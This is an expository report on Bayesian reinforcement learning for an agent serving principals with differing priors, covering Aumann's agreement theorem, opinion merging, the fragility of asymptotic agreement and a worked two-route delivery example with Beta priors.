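# Principals with Different Priors in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning

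## The agent, its principals and their priors

Bayesian reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent should act, step by step, in an environment it does not fully understand. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might respond to its actions, and revises this distribution as it sees what happens. The basic theory involves only one party, the agent, so it has only one prior. Many agents, though, act on behalf of others, called principals, as a fund manager does for clients or software does for its owners. Principals may disagree with each other or with the agent about how the environment will respond.

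The subject joins two literatures that long had little contact. Economists and game theorists asked whether rational people can disagree at all, and mostly considered a single moment when everyone's opinions are public. Researchers in reinforcement learning and operations research asked how to plan over many steps. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, guessed that this separation was why no one worked out until 2017 what an agent should do for principals whose beliefs differ.

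### States, actions and observations

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At every step the environment is in some *state*, a full description of everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities, called the *dynamics*, that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent does not see the new state but receives an *observation*, which may be a poor guide to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines the model by eight items: the sets of states, actions and observations, the dynamics T, the observation probabilities Z, a reward for each transition, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over the starting state.

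A *policy* assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible *history*, which is the record of what the agent has done and observed so far. It uses the history because the agent cannot see the state. In the simplest case, the *utility* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and a policy's value is the expected value of that sum. Two people who care about the same rewards can value the same policy differently because each takes the expectation under their own probabilities.

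Histories grow without limit, but the agent need not carry them around. It is enough to keep a belief b, which gives a probability for each state, and to revise it by Bayes' rule after taking action a and observing o:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state s′ before the observation came in. The factor in front weights each state by how likely it made the observation, and the sign ∝ means "up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1". In Garrido-Merchán's example, a sensor reports which of two rooms holds an object, and it is right 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" raises the agent's belief in the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The belief is all the agent needs to keep from the history. Its problem is then equivalent to one with nothing hidden,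 in which the belief is the state. But beliefs form a continuum, so the agent cannot plan by going through them one at a time.

### Unknown dynamics as part of the hidden state

So far the agent has known the dynamics but not the state. An agent that has to learn does not know the dynamics either. Bayesian reinforcement learning handles this by including whatever is unknown about the dynamics, θ, in the hidden state, which becomes the pair (s, θ). θ is drawn from the prior once, at the start, and then stays fixed. The agent may observe s fully, but it never observes θ. This is an ordinary POMDP, so the belief update above applies, and part of the belief is now a posterior over θ, which is the prior revised by the evidence. This problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and Garrido-Merchán traces it to work by Duff in 2002.

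Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a racing game in which the driver does not know how slippery the track is. After some experience c, the driver's posterior is

p(θ | c) = p(c | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(c | x) p(x) dx

The denominator is the probability that the prior as a whole gave to what happened. For a single learner it is just the constant that makes the posterior sum to one, but it matters when comparing two priors. Hoppmann and Scholz note that the posterior is generally too hard to compute, so practical systems approximate it. They also note that the best driver will brake and steer a little in the first laps to learn how the track behaves, even though this loses time.

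The agent needs no separate instruction to experiment in this way, because its calculation already includes the gain from knowing more. Garrido-Merchán works out a case with two slot-machine arms and three pulls. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a single pull, the arms are equally good. Over three pulls, an agent that sticks to the known arm earns 1.5 on average. The optimal policy tries the unknown arm first, then pulls it again if it paid and otherwise switches to the known arm. This policy earns about 1.67 on average, so the information is worth the difference, one sixth.

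### Two routes, two principals

The rest of this report uses a small example with the same structure. An agent makes deliveries and can take either of two routes. The risky route succeeds with an unknown probability θ and gives a reward of 1 on success and 0 on failure. The safe route always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent works for Alice and Bob, who both care only about maximizing the total reward.

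Alice's prior over θ is Beta(4,2) and Bob's is Beta(2,4). A Beta(a, b) prior works like a record of a successes and b failures from before the first trip, and each real trip adds one to the matching count. The mean is a/(a + b), so Alice puts the chance of success on the first trip at 2/3 and Bob puts it at 1/3. (The density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1−θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so Beta(1,1) is the flat prior of the slot-machine example.) A larger a + b means a firmer opinion; Beta(40,20) has the same mean as Beta(4,2), but it takes about ten times as much evidence to shift it by the same amount.

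For a single delivery, Alice wants the risky route, which she values at 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the safe route. Bob wants the safe route. Alice's prior assigns a probability of about 0.19 to θ being below one half, in which case the safe route is better. Bob's prior assigns the same probability to θ being above one half.

### Aims, information and priors

If Alice asks for the risky route and Bob for the safe one, we cannot tell from their requests alone whether they disagree about θ or want different things. They might agree about θ, but a failed delivery might lose Bob a customer and not affect Alice. Their utility functions would then differ, and learning more about the road might not lead them to choose the same route. The route example rules this out by giving them the same aim. Principals who also differ in their aims are discussed later, along with the policy that both would accept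 in advance.

They might also disagree because they have seen different things. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Robert Aumann (1976) imagines two people who start from the same flat prior about a coin and each toss it four times in private. One gets three heads and a tail, and the other gets a head and three tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, and their full distributions are Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,4), the same as Alice's and Bob's. But the coin-tossers can resolve their disagreement by pooling their tosses, which gives them four heads and four tails and brings both their probabilities to one half.

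Alice and Bob have no tosses to pool. The entries in their tallies are imagined, and only describe what each of them tends to expect before seeing any evidence. Two people differ in their priors when they both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same data (here, none so far) and still give different answers. In life, people differ in both their priors and their information, and *Public Disagreement*, a paper in economic theory, models such a population. The distinction matters for an agent with several principals, because sharing all the information among them removes a difference in information but may leave a difference in priors unchanged.

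Much of economics assumes a common prior, meaning that people's probabilities differ only because their information does. Aumann credits John Harsanyi with the view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes a later formulation by Aumann, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". Morris (1995) asks why economists let tastes vary from person to person but not probabilities. Most economists rely on Savage's theory of expected utility, which derives both separately for each decision maker.

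### Can people with a common prior disagree?

Aumann's theorem is the best-known consequence of the assumption. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both people know the two posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

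To prove this, suppose each person learns only which of several cells contains the true state of the world, where the two people may divide the states into cells differently. If their probabilities for the event, q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge, they must hold throughout some set C of states that contains the true one and consists of whole cells for both people. The first person assigns the event probability q₁ in each of their cells within C, so averaging over those cells gives a probability of q₁ given C. In the same way, the second person's probability given C is q₂. Two people with the same prior give the event the same probability given C, so q₁ = q₂.

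The last step depends on the common prior. Without it, the probability given C can be 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob, and they can repeatedly tell each other these figures without either having a reason to change their own.

Common knowledge matters as well, as Aumann shows with an example that has four equally likely states and an event that occurs in states 1 and 4. The first person learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. In state 1, the first person's probability for the event is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. They can go on differing because these probabilities are not common knowledge. The second person cannot rule out state 3, in which the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1, so the second does not know that the first knows it.

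Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. He considered this inconclusive evidence against a common prior, because each person may attribute the other's view to systematic errors of reasoning.

### The case against differing priors

*Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004), reviews the results that came after Aumann's and finds that most of his assumptions can be dropped. People need not be perfect Bayesians or have strict common knowledge of each other's opinions. It is enough if they share a confident belief about those opinions, and the more confident the belief, the less their opinions can differ. Cowen and Hanson give the example of two witnesses, John and Mary, who saw the same car speed off. If Mary thinks that John would believe what she believes given the same information, then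 his opinion is evidence about what he saw, and she has no good reason to prefer her own glimpse just because it was hers. She should not even be able to predict whether his next estimate of the car's age will be above or below the one she has just given. Real people predict this easily, because they know that the other person will not move all the way to their estimate.

The common prior is the assumption that does make a big difference. Cowen and Hanson don't settle which differences in priors are rational. They ask instead whether people live up to the standards they apply to others, which they find an easier question, and they suspect that people don't. They think the best explanation of ordinary disagreement is that people have priors which favour themselves, in that each starts out convinced of reasoning better than the rest. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought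 they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People disapprove of such priors in others, so Cowen and Hanson tentatively call typical disagreements dishonest. But their argument is about self-favouring priors, and it hardly applies to Alice and Bob, who disagree about a road and need not have any view about which of them is cleverer.

A later argument applies to them directly. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what a person should think about where their own prior came from. He imagines an earlier standpoint, with its own "pre-prior" q, from which it is still uncertain which priors nature will hand out. He then asks for consistency between the two standpoints. Person i's actual prior pᵢ should be what one gets by updating the pre-prior on the news of who received which prior:

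qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E), for every event E

The condition has severe consequences, although it looks mild. Suppose E is success on the first trip, and Alice's prior gives it probability 2/3 while Bob's gives it 1/3. Conditional on nature having swapped their priors, Alice's pre-prior must give E probability 1/3. She must therefore believe that she would have been pessimistic about the road only if it had been more likely to be bad. She must also believe that Bob's prior gives her no further information about the road once she knows her own. Bob must believe the same with the roles reversed.

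This is hard to reconcile with any ordinary account of how people get their temperaments. Hanson argues that if optimism were genetic, siblings would inherit it at random under Mendel's rules, regardless of whether optimism is warranted. Anyone who accepts both that account and the consistency condition cannot let their prior depend on which genes they happened to inherit. So people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

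How much this proves depends on the consistency condition, which rationality may not require. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary sympathetic to the paper, calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that Alice and Bob ought to share a prior if they agree about how they came to be an optimist and a pessimist. The theorem does not determine which prior they should share, and an agent that has to choose a route this morning must do so while their priors still differ.

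### Critch's reply

In the 2020 interview, Filan asked Critch about this line of work and whether it was crazy to have principals who disagree. Critch answered that both of Aumann's assumptions are "robustly wrong" as descriptions of people. He said that where the theorem needs a 1 on some scale of agreement, one can get about 0.3.

On the common prior, he argued that any sensible way of treating a person as a Bayesian sets the prior very early, before they have had much contact with others. People differ in their genes and the culture they grew up in, and even educated adults have mostly dealt with people from their own culture.

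Critch was equally doubtful about common knowledge. Filan objected that people surely do have disputes in which both sides know they are in one. Critch gave the example of two people arguing over whether people should have privacy from AI systems. They clarify their terms and narrow the dispute to a prediction about whether people will end up distressed without privacy. They stop there without settling what "distressed" means, and one of them may be counting a slight sweat as distress. In his experience, a persistent disagreement always turns out, after more talk, to contain some confusion or difference in information that neither party had noticed.

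Critch disagrees with Cowen and Hanson about the size of these gaps. They allowed for misunderstanding, but argued that if John and Mary think it unlikely, their opinions can differ only a little. Critch thinks it is likely. But his point about common knowledge also weakens his own model to some extent. If talking long enough always reveals a difference in information or meaning, then that difference explains part of what looks like a disagreement between priors, and a model that fixes two priors at the start will overstate the disagreement. His point about upbringing and culture does not have this problem, and it is the better reason for taking differing priors seriously.

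Critch also wants people with different beliefs, not only different preferences, to be able to share control of powerful AI systems, because he thinks sharing is fairer and gives them less to fight over. For that practical purpose, it hardly matters whether ideal reasoners would still disagree.

Filan suggested that people can revise their priors by argument, for instance when they learn a new rule of inference. Critch replied that somebody who does this has changed which Bayesian they are, and is not behaving as a Bayesian at that moment. Real people and computers change their minds just by thinking, without any new observation, and Critch called his framework's neglect of this a major shortcoming. Alice and Bob, by contrast, change their opinions about the risky route only when the agent takes it and they see whether it succeeds.

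## How two priors change on the same evidence

Suppose the agent sends its first ten deliveries by the risky route, and eight of them succeed. Alice and Bob both see the results. Adding these to their counts turns Alice's Beta(4,2) into Beta(12,4) and Bob's Beta(2,4) into Beta(10,6). Alice now puts the chance of success on the next trip at 12/16, or 0.75, and Bob puts it at 10/16, or 0.625. Both figures are above one half, so for a single further delivery they both want the risky route. They still disagree about the road, but the disagreement no longer affects the choice. (Ten trips by the safe route would have taught them nothing, a complication for later.)

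The counts add because of the form of the Beta density. If θ is the chance of success, a record of s successes and f failures has probability θˢ(1−θ)ᶠ. Multiplying this by a Beta(a, b) density gives a function proportional to θᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1−θ)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹, so the updated density is Beta(a+s, b+f). Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* to a kind of data when updating on that data keeps it in the same family.

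After n trips, Alice's forecast is (4+s)/(6+n) and Bob's is (2+s)/(6+n). The difference is 2/(6+n), whatever the results were. It starts at 1/3 and falls to 1/8 after ten trips and to about 0.02 after a hundred.

Whether Alice and Bob choose the same route does depend on the results. For a single delivery, they want different routes whenever the numbers of successes and failures so far differ by less than two. If the risky route's true success rate is exactly one half, the two counts will never stop returning to a tie, and Alice and Bob will disagree each time. But after many trips, the choice makes little difference to either of them. At a tie after 1,000 trips, Alice values the risky route at 0.501 and Bob values it at 0.499, while both value the safe route at 0.5.

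### How well each prior predicted the results

Alice's prior predicted these ten trips better than Bob's did. We can measure how much better by comparing their *predictive probabilities*. A principal's predictive probability is the probability that their prior gave to the observations that occurred, given the agent's actions. It is the denominator in the formula for the posterior, and we can find it by multiplying together the probabilities that the principal would have given, just before each trip, to what was then observed.

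If the eight successes came first, Alice's forecasts for them were 4/6, 5/7 and so on up to 11/13, and her forecasts for the two failures were 2/14 and 3/15. The product of these ten forecasts is 1/273, or about 0.0037. Bob's forecasts were 2/6, 3/7 and so on up to 9/13 for the successes, then 4/14 and 5/15 for the failures. Their product is 2/3003, or about 0.00067. Both products are the same for any order of the results.

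Both numbers are tiny, as they would be for any exact record of ten trips, so only their ratio is informative. Alice's predictive probability is 5.5 times Bob's. For these two priors, the likelihood ratio after any record simplifies to

(s+2)(s+3) / ((f+2)(f+3))

which gives 10·11/(4·5) = 5.5 here. An onlooker who had started out undecided about which of the two priors was the better guide to the road would now favour Alice's with probability 0.85. The same ratio later governs how much influence each principal has over the agent.

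The ratio does not grow forever, though. If the risky route succeeds 80% of the time in the long run, the formula approaches (0.8/0.2)², so even endless evidence favours Alice by only 16 to 1. Bob's prior gave a success rate of 0.8 a sixteenth of the density that Alice's did. Once both of them know the rate, they make the same predictions, so further evidence favours neither.

### Why forecasts merge

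David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that something similar happens very generally, under one condition called absolute continuity. An opinion Q is absolutely continuous with respect to an opinion P if every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) restates the theorem for sequences of zeros and ones. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and the two people who hold these opinions see the same growing record, then the person who holds Q should be certain in advance that their forecasts will merge.

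Merging in this strong sense means that the *largest* gap between the two people's probabilities, over all events that future observations could settle, shrinks to zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the example of two people watching flips of a coin whose bias they don't know. They come to agree about the next flip and about whether more than half of all the remaining flips will land heads.

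The likelihood ratio helps to explain why this happens. Let R be the probability of the record so far under Q, divided by its probability under P. Each new stretch of data multiplies R by the ratio of Q's forecast for that stretch to P's, so R changes whenever the two forecasts differ. Under P, the expected value of R after the next observation equals its present value. Since R is also never negative, the martingale convergence theorem implies that it converges. Absolute continuity ensures that, under Q, the limit is neither zero nor infinite. Once R has almost stopped changing, the two forecasts for almost any further stretch of data must be almost the same.

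Alice's and Bob's priors both give positive density to every success rate between 0 and 1, so neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. Each can therefore be certain that their forecasts will merge.

Before the first trip, Alice expects about 6.7 successes in ten, which would raise Bob's forecast to about 0.54 on average. Bob expects about 3.3 successes, which would lower Alice's forecast to about 0.46. Each therefore expects ten trips to persuade the other to switch to their own preferred route. Liang presents a more general result, due to Kartik, Lee and Suen, in which each person expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own current view. The result holds when higher observations always point to higher values of the unknown quantity and one person is more optimistic throughout, as Alice is.

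### How fast opinions merge

The theorem concerns only the limit, so it doesn't bound how many trips it takes for the forecasts to become close. If Alice and Bob had priors ten times as strong, Beta(40,20) and Beta(20,40), the same ten trips would leave their forecasts at 0.69 and 0.40, and they would still want different routes. The gap after n trips would be 20/(60+n), so it would take a hundred trips to bring their forecasts as close as ten trips did with the original priors. An agent that operates for only a short time may never collect enough evidence for its principals' priors to stop mattering.

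The gap between two forecasts can also grow at first. In the route example it shrinks from the start, but only because Alice's and Bob's priors are equally firm (each pair of counts adds up to 6). Suppose a third person, Carol, holds Beta(40,20). Her forecast for the first trip is 2/3, the same as Alice's. After twenty trips with sixteen successes, Alice's forecast is 0.77 and Carol's is 0.70. The same evidence moved Alice's forecast further because her prior was less firm.

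Catalano and Lavenant (2025), in *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures*, analyse this effect for Dirichlet processes, which are priors over whole probability distributions. (When there are only two possible outcomes, a Dirichlet process is a Beta prior.) Each has a best guess about the distribution and a number α that measures confidence in the guess, like the total of the counts. For two people with the same guess and different confidence, the gap between their forecasts is a product of two terms. One is the distance between the shared guess and the data so far, which usually settles down. The other is

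(α₂ − α₁)n / ((α₁ + n)(α₂ + n))

This second term rises until n is about √(α₁α₂), then falls towards zero. For Alice and Carol, it peaks at about 19 trips. In one of Catalano and Lavenant's simulations, two people had confidence levels of 10 and 500, and their forecasts kept moving apart until about the 64th observation.

In the long run, the distance between the two posteriors shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Catalano and Lavenant prove this without assuming anything about where the data come from. Blackwell and Dubins prove only that the posteriors merge with probability one according to one of the two opinions, so their guarantee may not hold if both opinions are wrong. The 1/n rate depends on the priors being of the same type. When Catalano and Lavenant compare a Dirichlet process with a related prior that gives new values more probability, merging is slower, and the two posteriors never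 merge if the number of distinct values keeps growing in proportion to the data.

### Priors that rule something out

Suppose Bob is sure that the risky route succeeds at most half the time and treats every rate from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely. The true rate is 0.8. Alice's forecast will approach 0.8, but Bob's will approach 0.5 and never exceed it. His prior gave probability zero to every higher rate, and multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves zero. When a prior excludes the truth, the posterior generally concentrates on the remaining candidate closest to it. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount per observation by which the candidate's log-probability for the data falls short of the truth's. Bob's closest candidate is 0.5, so he will always prefer the safe route.

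Bob is certain that his forecasts and Alice's will merge, because her prior covers everything he thinks possible. He thinks the rate is below one half and that Alice will find this out. But Alice gives probability 0.81 to a rate above one half, in which case their forecasts will never merge. Their expectations differ because Bob's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Alice's, but hers is not absolutely continuous with respect to his.

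People can also break the condition without ruling out any finite record. If Alice is certain that the rate is exactly 0.6 and Bob is certain that it is exactly 0.7, both give positive probability to every finite run of results. But each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other is certain of. Neither will ever change their forecast, and the likelihood ratio will go to zero or infinity. Pomatto and colleagues show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient.

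The usual advice is to assign zero probability only to logical impossibilities. That would fix the route example, but it would not prevent another failure, which Pomatto and colleagues describe. The 1962 theorem assumes *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities, but Savage's axioms for rational choice do not require it. Without this rule, an opinion can be a mixture of two others that agree about every finite record and disagree only about infinite ones. No amount of data could then favour one part of the mixture over the other, so the opinions of a person who holds the mixture will never merge with those of a person who holds one of its parts. This problem does not arise for the priors that practical systems use, because they are countably additive.

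### Opposite conclusions from one reading

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed about what a result means. A successful trip makes a high θ more likely for both of them, by the same factor. They may disagree about less direct evidence.

Suppose the risky route crosses a bridge, and both principals think the probability that it is sound is 0.5. A sensor that is right 90% of the time reports "sound". Alice trusts the sensor and raises her probability to 0.9. Bob is 80% sure that somebody wired the sensor backwards, inverting its output. He therefore thinks it would report "sound" with probability 0.2·0.9 + 0.8·0.1 = 0.26 if the bridge were sound, and with probability 0.74 if it were not, so he lowers his probability to 0.26.

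Alice and Bob have both applied Bayes' rule correctly. Two people who assign the same probabilities to a report under each hypothesis must multiply their odds by the same factor, so they cannot move in opposite directions. To do that, they must disagree about something else that affects how to interpret the report. Alice and Bob could agree about how normal and inverted sensors behave but disagree about which kind they have. Bob moves against the report if he gives inversion a probability above one half, and he learns nothing from the sensor if he gives it exactly one half.

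More readings widen the gap between the two principals. If the sensor keeps reporting "sound" about nine times in ten, Alice's probability that the bridge is sound approaches 1. Bob has two explanations, a sound bridge with a normal sensor and an unsound bridge with an inverted one. They fit the readings equally well, so the odds between them stay where his prior put them, at 1 to 4. His probability for a sound bridge settles at 0.2, and the gap grows from 0.64 after the first reading to 0.8.

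The merging theorem still holds here, and Alice and Bob both come to expect "sound" from the next reading with probability 0.9. Their forecasts of the readings were identical from the start, because each of them gave equal odds to a long run of mostly "sound" and a long run of mostly "unsound". The likelihood ratio between them is therefore always 1, so although they disagree about the bridge, no reading from it can show that either of them is the better predictor.

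A reading from a different bridge that everybody already knows is sound would help. If the sensor reported "sound" there, Bob's probability that the sensor is inverted would drop from 0.8 to 0.31. The first reading would then be evidence that the bridge on the route is sound, and his probability that it is sound would be 0.65.

### Small doubts about the evidence

Bob's doubts about the sensor are large, but small doubts may also keep people's beliefs apart. Economists could defend the common prior as the result of learning if small doubts did correspondingly little harm, because people with a long shared experience would then end up with similar beliefs. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, find this defence weaker than economists generally presume.

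In the simplest version of their model, there is a hidden state, A or B, and two people have different priors about it. Both see the same endless sequence of signals. Given the state, each signal is independent of the others and has a fixed probability of being "a", but the two people are uncertain about this probability. Person i has a density fᵢ(ρ | A) over the long-run frequency ρ of "a" signals if the state is A, and fᵢ(ρ | B) if it is B. In what Acemoglu and colleagues call the standard model, each density is concentrated at a single point, so each person knows the long-run frequency of "a" signals in each state.

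With enough signals, both people learn ρ. Person i's odds then approach

Pᵢ(B)/Pᵢ(A) · fᵢ(ρ | B)/fᵢ(ρ | A)

The number of signals no longer appears in this formula, because further signals add no information once ρ is known. The effect of the evidence depends only on how plausible the person found that frequency under each state before seeing any data.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone gives at least a little density to every frequency. Without this assumption, someone can hold a mistaken belief about a frequency that no evidence will change. Suppose Alice is certain that the sensor is right exactly 90% of the time, and then sees a thousand reports in a row that read "sound". Under her model, this had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. She concludes that the bridge is sound, but still expects the next report to read "sound" with probability 0.9, because her prior rules out any other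 accuracy for the sensor.

Too much certainty can even make two people certain of opposite conclusions, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Both principals are sure that a sound bridge gives "sound" reports at least 75% of the time. For an unsound bridge, Alice allows any rate up to 25%, but Bob allows at most 0.1%. The reports read "sound" 20% of the time, and Alice becomes certain that the bridge is unsound. Bob has ruled out a rate of 20% under either hypothesis. Of the rates he allows, 75% is the closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so he becomes certain that the bridge is sound.

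Now suppose Alice and Bob are each slightly unsure of the sensor's accuracy. Alice starts with a probability of 2/3 that the bridge is sound, and Bob starts with 1/3. Alice is 99% sure that the sensor's accuracy is within half a percentage point of 90%, and Bob is 99% sure that it is within half a percentage point of 88%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%. This is the paper's main example with specific numbers.

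If the reports read "sound" 90% of the time, Alice sees what she expected from a sound bridge. If the bridge were unsound, the sensor would have to be right only 10% of the time, which she considers about 10,000 times less plausible, so she becomes practically certain that the bridge is sound. Bob expected 88%, so accuracies of 90% and 10% both fall in the region over which he spread his last 1%, and he finds them equally plausible. He therefore learns nothing about the bridge from the reports and stays at 1/3.

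If the reports read "sound" 88% of the time, Bob becomes practically certain and Alice stays at 2/3. If neither expected the observed frequency, both keep their starting opinions. They end up at least 1/3 apart on every possible record. Before the first report, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other won't.

Making the doubts smaller does not make Alice and Bob expect to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues let the leftover probability, the width of each band and the distance between the bands all go to zero together, keeping the bands just far enough apart not to overlap. Alice and Bob share the same exact model of the sensor in the limit, but at every step before it they are nearly certain of lasting disagreement. The paper's general theorems show that small doubts barely reduce a person's confidence that they will learn the truth. But for every standard model,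 there is some way of adding vanishingly small doubts that leaves both people almost sure they will never agree.

### When small doubts matter

"Some way" covers many possibilities, and Bob's doubts in this example are peculiar, because a person who expects 88% would normally find 90% far more believable than 10%. With his actual opinions, Bob is nearly certain that the bridge is sound if 88% of the reports are "sound", but his probability falls back to 1/3 if 90% are.

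Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reversal in general terms. Traces of radioactive residue at one site are evidence that a country has a secret nuclear weapons programme, and traces at three sites are stronger evidence, but traces at every site would make an inspector suspect the instruments. This argument is convincing for extreme results, but much less so for a difference of two percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that agreement can fail even when more "sound" reports never count against a sound bridge. That result is weaker, because each person gives lasting disagreement only some positive probability, whereas in the earlier result they were nearly sure of it.

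Their most useful result is a test for whether agreement survives small doubts, when the likelihood ratios converge uniformly as the doubts shrink. Alice expects a certain frequency if the bridge is sound. As the doubts shrink, the likelihood Bob gives that frequency for an unsound bridge must become negligible relative to the likelihood he gives it for a sound one. The same must hold with the two states swapped, and with Alice and Bob's roles exchanged. Agreement survives if and only if all of these conditions hold.

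Whether the test is passed often depends on how people treat large errors. Suppose Alice expects the sensor to be right 90% of the time, Bob expects 60%, and the sensor reports "sound" 90% of the time. For Bob, either the bridge is sound and his estimate was off by 0.3, or it is unsound, in which case he expected 40% of the reports to be "sound" and was off by 0.5. If his errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the larger error is about 3,000 times less likely than the smaller one. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 80 trillion times less likely. As Bob's doubts about his estimate of the sensor shrink, he becomes as sure as Alice that the bridge is sound.

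If the density of his errors instead falls off only as the inverse square of their size, the smaller miss is 2.8 times as likely as the larger one. Reducing his uncertainty doesn't change this factor, because it rescales both misses equally. If he started at even odds, he ends with a probability of 0.74 that the bridge is sound, and further reports won't change it.

So agreement survives small doubts when the distribution has thin tails, as the normal and exponential distributions do, but not when it has power-law tails, as the Pareto and t-distributions do. (A summary list in the published paper reverses these two cases, but the derivation above it and the paper's introduction support the version given here.) Acemoglu and colleagues point out that power-law tails are not unusual. A person who believes that errors are normal but is unsure of their variance has, in effect, a t-distribution.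 Anyone unsure how far to trust their own model of the sensor may be in this position.

The lasting gap can still be small. If Bob had expected the sensor to be right 80% of the time instead of 60%, then with the same inverse-square tails he would end at 0.98, close enough to Alice's certainty for most purposes. For power-law tails, the gap shrinks to zero as the two people's expectations about the sensor converge. Large and permanent disagreement therefore requires either quite different ideas about how the evidence works or doubts as jagged as those in the main example. Different ideas about the evidence seem common. Acemoglu and colleagues mention economists who read the same estimate of peer effects differently, because those who expected small effects are more inclined to distrust the data or the method.

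Expecting to disagree later can also change what people do now. In the paper's example, an optimist wants to buy an asset that pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B. Suppose the optimist gives A probability 2/3 and the owner gives it 1/3. If both expect to agree after seeing the signals, the optimist buys now for 1/3 and expects to gain 1/3. With small doubts of the jagged kind, the optimist expects to learn the state while the owner stays at 1/3 and is still willing to sell at that price. Waiting, and buying only if the state is A, then has an expected gain of 2/3 · (1 − 1/3) = 4/9, so the optimist waits.

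These results describe beliefs after infinitely many signals. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, if the standard model leads to agreement, people with small enough doubts will agree closely for an arbitrarily long stretch before that limit. Early on, they disagree because their priors differ. A moderate number of signals then brings them together, just as it would if they had no doubts. They separate only when the record is long enough to reveal fine differences in frequency, which they interpret differently. In one computed example, two people start with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and know the accuracy of the signals to about the third digit. Their expected disagreement falls from 1/3 at first, begins to climb quickly after about 30 signals, and eventually approaches 5/9.

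## When the agent's actions decide what evidence arrives

So far, the evidence has arrived regardless of what Alice and Bob believed, but in reinforcement learning the agent's policy determines what evidence there is. If the agent never sends a delivery by the risky route, neither principal learns anything about θ. After a thousand trips by the safe route, Alice still puts the chance of success on the risky route at 2/3 and Bob still puts it at 1/3. The likelihood ratio between them is still 1, because both predicted each reward of 0.5 with certainty.

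This does not contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers forecasts of what the agent will observe under the policy it follows. Alice and Bob agreed on those forecasts from the start, but they can disagree forever about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

Evidence about one action is sometimes also evidence about another. If Alice and Bob both thought that flooding was the main danger on both routes, they could learn about one route from trips on the other. But they would have to agree about how the routes are connected, and in the example the routes aren't connected, since the safe route always gives a reward of 0.5.

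### Planning with Bob's prior

Suppose the agent has three deliveries to make and plans with Bob's prior. Sending the first by the risky route has an expected reward of 1/3, which is 1/6 less than the safe route's 1/2. The agent can make up this difference only if the result might lead it to a better choice later. But one success would raise Bob's forecast for the risky route to 3/7, and two would raise it to 1/2, which only equals the safe route's expected reward. The agent therefore makes all three deliveries by the safe route and learns nothing about the risky one.

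An agent with Alice's prior takes the risky route at once because it already expects a higher reward there. It would do so even if it placed no value on information, so the evidence it gathers is a by-product. It won't switch until failures outnumber successes by at least two.

If the true success rate is 0.2, Alice's agent loses some rewards, but the failures will tend to correct her forecast. Bob's agent gives up 0.3 per delivery if the true rate is 0.8, and nothing it observes will reveal the loss.

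### When a longer horizon changes Bob's choice

When more deliveries remain, the agent has more chances to use what it learns from a success on the risky route. Working backwards from the last delivery gives the optimal policy for Bob's prior, which always takes the safe route unless at least 32 deliveries remain. With exactly 32, trying the risky route is only just worthwhile, and the agent returns to the safe route for good if the first trip fails. Bob thinks that failure has a probability of 2/3. Even if the risky route's true success rate is 0.8, the agent has a one in five chance of abandoning the better route after a single trip.

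For an endless series of deliveries with discounting, the agent's choice depends on the *Gittins index* of the risky route, which is the sure reward per delivery that would make the agent indifferent between the two routes. A table in *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives the index for Beta priors at a single discount factor. The index is 0.725 for Alice's prior and 0.398 for Bob's, so at that discount factor Bob's agent would stay on the safe route forever. Each index exceeds that principal's forecast, 0.667 for Alice and 0.333 for Bob, by the value of the chance to learn.

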